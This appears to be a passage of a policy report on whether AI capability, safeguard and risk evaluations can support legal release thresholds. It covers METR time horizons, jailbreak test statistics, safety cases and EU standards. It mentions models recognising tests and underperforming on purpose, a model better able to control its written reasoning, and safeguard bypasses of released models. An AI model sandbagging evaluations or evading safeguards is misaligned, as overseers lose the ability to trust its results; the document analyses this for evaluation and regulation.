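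The AI Office would also have had to give reasons for withdrawing Fable and show that the withdrawal was proportionate. Anthropic could have gone to the EU courts with its evidence that weaker models could do the same, and Fable would probably have stayed on sale in Europe during the dispute. That would have been better for users if the Amazon finding was as harmless as Anthropic says, and worse if the government knew of a danger it hasn't disclosed.

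Written procedures also protect companies from unequal treatment. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out in June. That suspicion is unproven, but the government can't easily rebut it without published criteria. The Commission may face similar suspicions if it pursues an American developer, but it will at least be able to point to duties that apply to every provider.

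Two restrictions in one summer, both imposed by an administration that opposes licensing, are poor evidence of how a permanent system of prior approval would perform. Officials published no test results, and nobody has shown that either restriction prevented an attack. The 13-day delay for GPT-5.6 also doesn't show that a formal authority could work that fast, because officials didn't have to meet a public standard of evidence or answer appeals.

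Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. That process would still need a way to judge how serious a bypass like Amazon's is, and the industry has no agreed scale. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same. The proposal doesn't yet include a score at which a government should take a model off the market.

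## Can today's evaluations support a pass-fail line?

Neither the EU nor the United States has published a pass-fail line that an advanced model must stay below before its developer may release it. The main defence for not having one is that the science isn't yet good enough to set it.

Today's evaluations could support a few coarse limits, but not a general finding that a model is safe. Good testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability. They find it much harder to show that a model lacks one or that its safeguards will hold, and nobody can yet estimate with much confidence how much harm a release would cause.

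### What could the line measure?

Legislators could limit what a model can do, how easily people get past its safeguards, or how much risk its release creates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "capability threshold" for a limit on abilities and "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

| Line | Invented example | What testers must measure |
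|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | No general release if the model can break into a well-defended network without help | The most the model can do with its safeguards off |
| Required strength of safeguards | Skilled attackers get past the safeguards in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | How often real attackers would succeed |
| Maximum estimated risk | The release adds less than 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of a given disaster | How likely and how severe the harm is, with and without the model |

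The Act's compute threshold serves none of these purposes. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but a useful first filter because companies can measure it early and easily.

A capability threshold can trigger a requirement for stronger safeguards rather than a ban, as in OpenAI's framework and the Code's tiers. A regulator would then have to measure both the capability and the safeguards.

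### How well can testers measure a dangerous ability?

A model's test results depend on how hard the testers try. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, tried language models on a set of hacking problems that Meta had published. It let the models run code, use a debugger and make several attempts. The best score on one group of problems rose from 0.05 to 1.00, mainly because of the way Google ran the test. In March 2026 Britain's AISI reported a similar effect from letting a model use more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated network attacks by up to 59%.

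METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how much work it takes to test a model seriously. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that gives it tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then makes around 1,000 runs on a separate set of tasks. People then check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR checks whether the model had a large enough budget. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. If a law set a pass mark without specifying such steps, a company could pass by putting little effort into testing its model.

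Capability tests provide much better grounds for blocking a model's release than for clearing it. Success shows that the model has the ability, whatever the tester's methods, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester gave up too soon. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in 12 out of 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A rule against general release of any model that can break into this network would have been easy to apply to Astra. Sol's failures would have been weaker evidence that it was safe, and it did take part in the Hugging Face break-in.

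Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a reassuring result may show only how the model behaves when tested. In its review of GPT-5, METR had an AI read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and concluded that this was unlikely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The approach also depends on testers being able to trust the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI has since found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. A pass mark would need a second rule setting how sure testers must be that the model was really trying.

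### What happens when a model outgrows the test?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR models the chance of completing a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

In early March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its analysis, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the model had nearly exhausted the test, which had few very long tasks. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

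Suppose a law had forbidden the release of models with a time horizon above 10 hours. On 20 March, METR (2026) published alternative analyses of the same results, and they show how Opus 4.6 would have fared:

- On all the tasks, its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, so the law would have blocked it.
- Without the 15% or so of tasks that are public, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, so the law would have let it through. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks.
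- If Opus 4.6 had also succeeded in every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have dropped to 9 hours. A strictly better performance would have turned a fail into a pass.

The last result arises because a few odd failures on very easy tasks make METR's formula fit a flatter curve, which reaches a 50% success rate at a longer task length. METR could choose from several other formulas that fit about as well, but a company with a lot of money at stake would argue for whichever one let its model pass.

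The task lengths are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of human testers' timings fell within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length. Where it had only an expert's guess, the factor was four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the speed at which they double changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Changing the tasks matters more. When METR (2026) updated its task pool in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

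METR's data are thus better at showing how fast models are improving than exactly how capable one model is, which is what a pass-fail line depends on. Moving the line isn't simple either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

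In November METR published results on longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a test that is twice as hard as it needs to be today will be only just hard enough by spring. Replacing it takes a lot of expert work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours, for example, takes 3,200 hours.

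### Evaluators disagree about what results mean

A high score on tasks with checkable answers may be a poor guide to performance on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures partly from other tests, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but even a large correction would leave a gap. METR's own November tests support the same concern. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that can't be checked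 automatically to remain hard to establish.

A regulator that bases a capability threshold on benchmark tasks may block models that can't do much harm in practice. It may also miss an ability that nobody knows how to score, such as the judgment to direct a long attack.

Evaluators with the same evidence can still disagree about it. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated a twofold speed-up, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

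That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the result falls above or below a line at twice the earlier speed. A line at five times the earlier speed would have worked, because the whole interval lies below it. Imprecise measurements can support a line as long as the model isn't close to it, but companies and regulators will argue mostly about models that are close.

### How many failed attacks prove that a safeguard works?

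If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. At a 1% success rate, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If people then make 100,000 attempts against the released model, up to about 1,000 could succeed.

To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts with no successes. At an hour each, they would take a skilled person about 170 years of full-time work. Automated attacks need far less labor, but thousands of variations on one idea don't count as thousands of independent attempts.

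Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation. The testers may all have missed the same trick. If a criminal finds it and posts it online, almost everyone who copies it may succeed. The average rate from the test would then no longer reflect the danger. Anthropic, the US government and AISI tested Fable's safeguards before its release, but Amazon's researchers found a bypass within days.

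A looser limit is easy to test. With 300 independent attempts, testers could show that the success rate was below 5% even if 8 succeeded. Astra would have failed such a test on its refusals alone, since it complied with 8.5% of disguised hacking requests. But a fair test would also have to cover OpenAI's filters and account monitoring, which partly depends on how the company responds to suspicious accounts over weeks.

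A 5% limit wouldn't stop an attacker who keeps trying, but it would expose a company with very poor safeguards, which is a realistic aim for a first rule.

### Could officials limit the risk itself?

Risk thresholds come closest to what the public cares about, and other industries have them. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear plants, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A fixed limit makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, after seeing its results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

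Nuclear engineers can build up such estimates from the failure rates of pumps and valves. For an AI model, someone would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse it, how much it improves their chances, and how much harm a success would do. Suppose the best guess for a given disaster is 1 in 100,000 a year, and each of those three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all three are off by that much in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 27, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 2.7 million to 1 in 3,700. That range runs from broadly acceptable to unacceptable on the British nuclear scale. Errors often partly cancel out, so the extremes are unlikely, but a factor of three is also optimistic for a kind of attack that has never happened.

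*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* finds that the Commission has never presented a method for calculating risk from the probability and severity of harm. The paper compares the problem to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which is ambiguous until the forecaster specifies what event it covers. It warns that if the law leaves the method to companies, they may engage in "risk hacking" by choosing the calculation that puts their system in a lower risk class. The warning is about classifying AI systems, but a provider facing a risk limit under Article 55 would have the same incentive.

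Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk threshold could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and they call current estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". They don't think a release decision should depend on a risk threshold alone.

### What is a fallible gate worth?

Every approval system makes mistakes, so unreliable tests don't by themselves rule out a deployment gate. If 10 of 100 new models were dangerous, a test that caught 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones would miss 2 dangerous models and flag 9 safe ones.

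| | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous models | 8 | 2 |
| 90 safe models | 9 | 81 |

A developer could truthfully complain that more than half of the blocked models are safe. But the share of dangerous models on the market falls from 10% to 2.4%, or 2 out of 83.

Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. Let D be the net harm from releasing a dangerous model and S the loss from blocking a safe one. Compared with releasing everything, the gate avoids 8D and costs 9S, so it is worthwhile if D is more than about 1.1 times S. If blocking a safe model costs €100 million and releasing a dangerous one does €1 billion of net harm, the gate avoids €8 billion of harm at a cost of €900 million. If a dangerous model does only €50 million of net harm, the gate avoids €400 million at the same cost, for a net loss of €500 million.

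With the same figures, even the gate is too permissive if D is more than about 40 times S. In that case it would be better to block all 100 models, which would stop the two dangerous ones that pass the test but also the 81 safe ones that pass.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the answer depends heavily on them. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, D would have to be about 12 times S for the gate to be worthwhile. But S would be small if developers could quickly fix the problem or appeal, because a wrongly blocked model would then lose weeks of sales rather than its whole market. The calculation also overstates the gate's benefit by comparing it with a world in which companies release everything. OpenAI and Anthropic already hold some models back, so the gate's only added benefit is blocking dangerous models that companies would have released.

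D is probably not large enough to justify stopping so many safe models for most of the harm a chatbot can do, such as bad advice or minor fraud, but it almost certainly is for help with a pandemic weapon. This is a reason for pass-fail tests limited to particular dangers, each with its own tolerance for error.

### Who should bear the doubt?

Critics can reply to the main defence of Article 55 that if nobody can reliably show a model is safe, that is equally a reason to refuse its release until somebody can. Regulators don't allow an untested medicine onto the market just because it is difficult to test. Weak evidence favours neither release nor refusal, so the law needs a rule for the meantime, and Article 55 lets the company decide.

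The reversal is a good reply to anyone who thinks that imprecise tests settle the question, but it works less well as a general rule. A developer can never prove that a model has no dangerous ability, so refusing release until it does would amount to a ban. Some of the evidence also emerges only when people use the model. Refusal by default is easiest to defend where a single mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible, as with a model whose weights anyone can download. For other models, officials could allow release to vetted customers first, which would limit the damage and produce some of the missing evidence.

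A legal criterion also doesn't have to be a score. British regulators require the operator of an offshore oil platform to submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the platform is safe enough for its particular use. Britain introduced the requirement after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator must accept the safety case before the platform can operate.

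Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it wouldn't cause one even though it could. Each argument needs different evidence. For example, the first needs demanding capability tests, while the second needs testers to try to defeat the safeguards. The developer would have to explain why its tests would have found a problem, so undemanding tests would weaken its case.

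Signatories of the Code already write something similar in their Model Reports, but they don't have to convince anyone before they release a model. Legislators could require this without waiting for better tests.

Safety cases can fail badly too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. A persuasive safety case doesn't protect anyone if its readers lack the skill or the will to challenge it. Judging safety cases would also give the AI Office a lot of discretion, and two competent reviewers could disagree, as METR's experience at Anthropic suggests. Companies would lose the certainty of a score, though nobody can honestly offer them one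 at present.

### Can the rules become stricter as tests improve?

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, make a careful case for starting without precise criteria. They compare broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a given test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour to demand. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles and moving towards rules over time.

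Schuett and colleagues also say that regulators and third parties must closely oversee how companies apply the principles, and that governments must urgently build up expertise. Defenders of Article 55 can easily forget these two recommendations, which are there because the paper doesn't assume that companies can be trusted. It assumes, among other things, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited knowledge. Schuett and colleagues add that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if some of their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

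The EU has adopted the principles, but its oversight is limited. Principles take more work to enforce than rules because officials have to argue each case, so they are an awkward choice for an AI Office with such a small safety unit. A few simple rules would save the office work. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could be rules from the start.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that officials could turn a vague principle into a usable line by first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out which abilities would push the risk above that level. Those abilities would become the capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

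For example, legislators might accept at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that a model's release leads to a major biological attack. Experts might then estimate that a model crosses this limit once 10% of untrained volunteers can complete a difficult laboratory step with its help. Testers would only have to measure how many volunteers succeed. The expert estimate could still be badly wrong, but it would be public, and officials could correct it for every company at once. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the acceptable risk. Regulators would have to decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much cost to impose on companies, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

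Choosing numbers without this work is easy but not very useful. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a system the lowest safety rating, "unacceptable", if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe. A system at 19% would escape that automatic veto. Unsafe actions can range from sending a rude email to deleting a hospital database, so one percentage can hardly suit every product. Raza and colleagues call testing the framework in real deployments an essential next step.

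### How far have European standards got?

A European harmonised standard could give such methods something close to the force of law, since companies that follow it are presumed to comply. Article 40 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) provides for standards on general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. But the European Commission says the standards now in preparation deal specifically with high-risk systems. They cover ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity.

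Even the standards being drafted to support the Act are late. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for them in May 2023. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The Commission's review comes after that. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 25 ongoing projects and 15 published standards in the responsible committee's programme, but found that the committee's work on robustness, meaning how reliably a system performs under changed conditions, left general-purpose models largely uncovered.

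If a standard for general-purpose models took as long as those for high-risk systems and work began in January 2027, it would arrive in mid-2030. At the current rate measured by METR, models' time horizons would double almost twelve times before then. A standard that listed today's test tasks would be useless by publication. It could last longer if it instead specified how to test, including minimum budgets, numbers of attempts and checks for deliberate underperformance. The AI Office could then update the tasks itself.

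A weak standard could also make enforcement harder than it is now. If the standard required only a lenient safeguard test, a company that passed would gain the presumption of conformity, and the AI Office would have to prove that the model's safeguards were inadequate.
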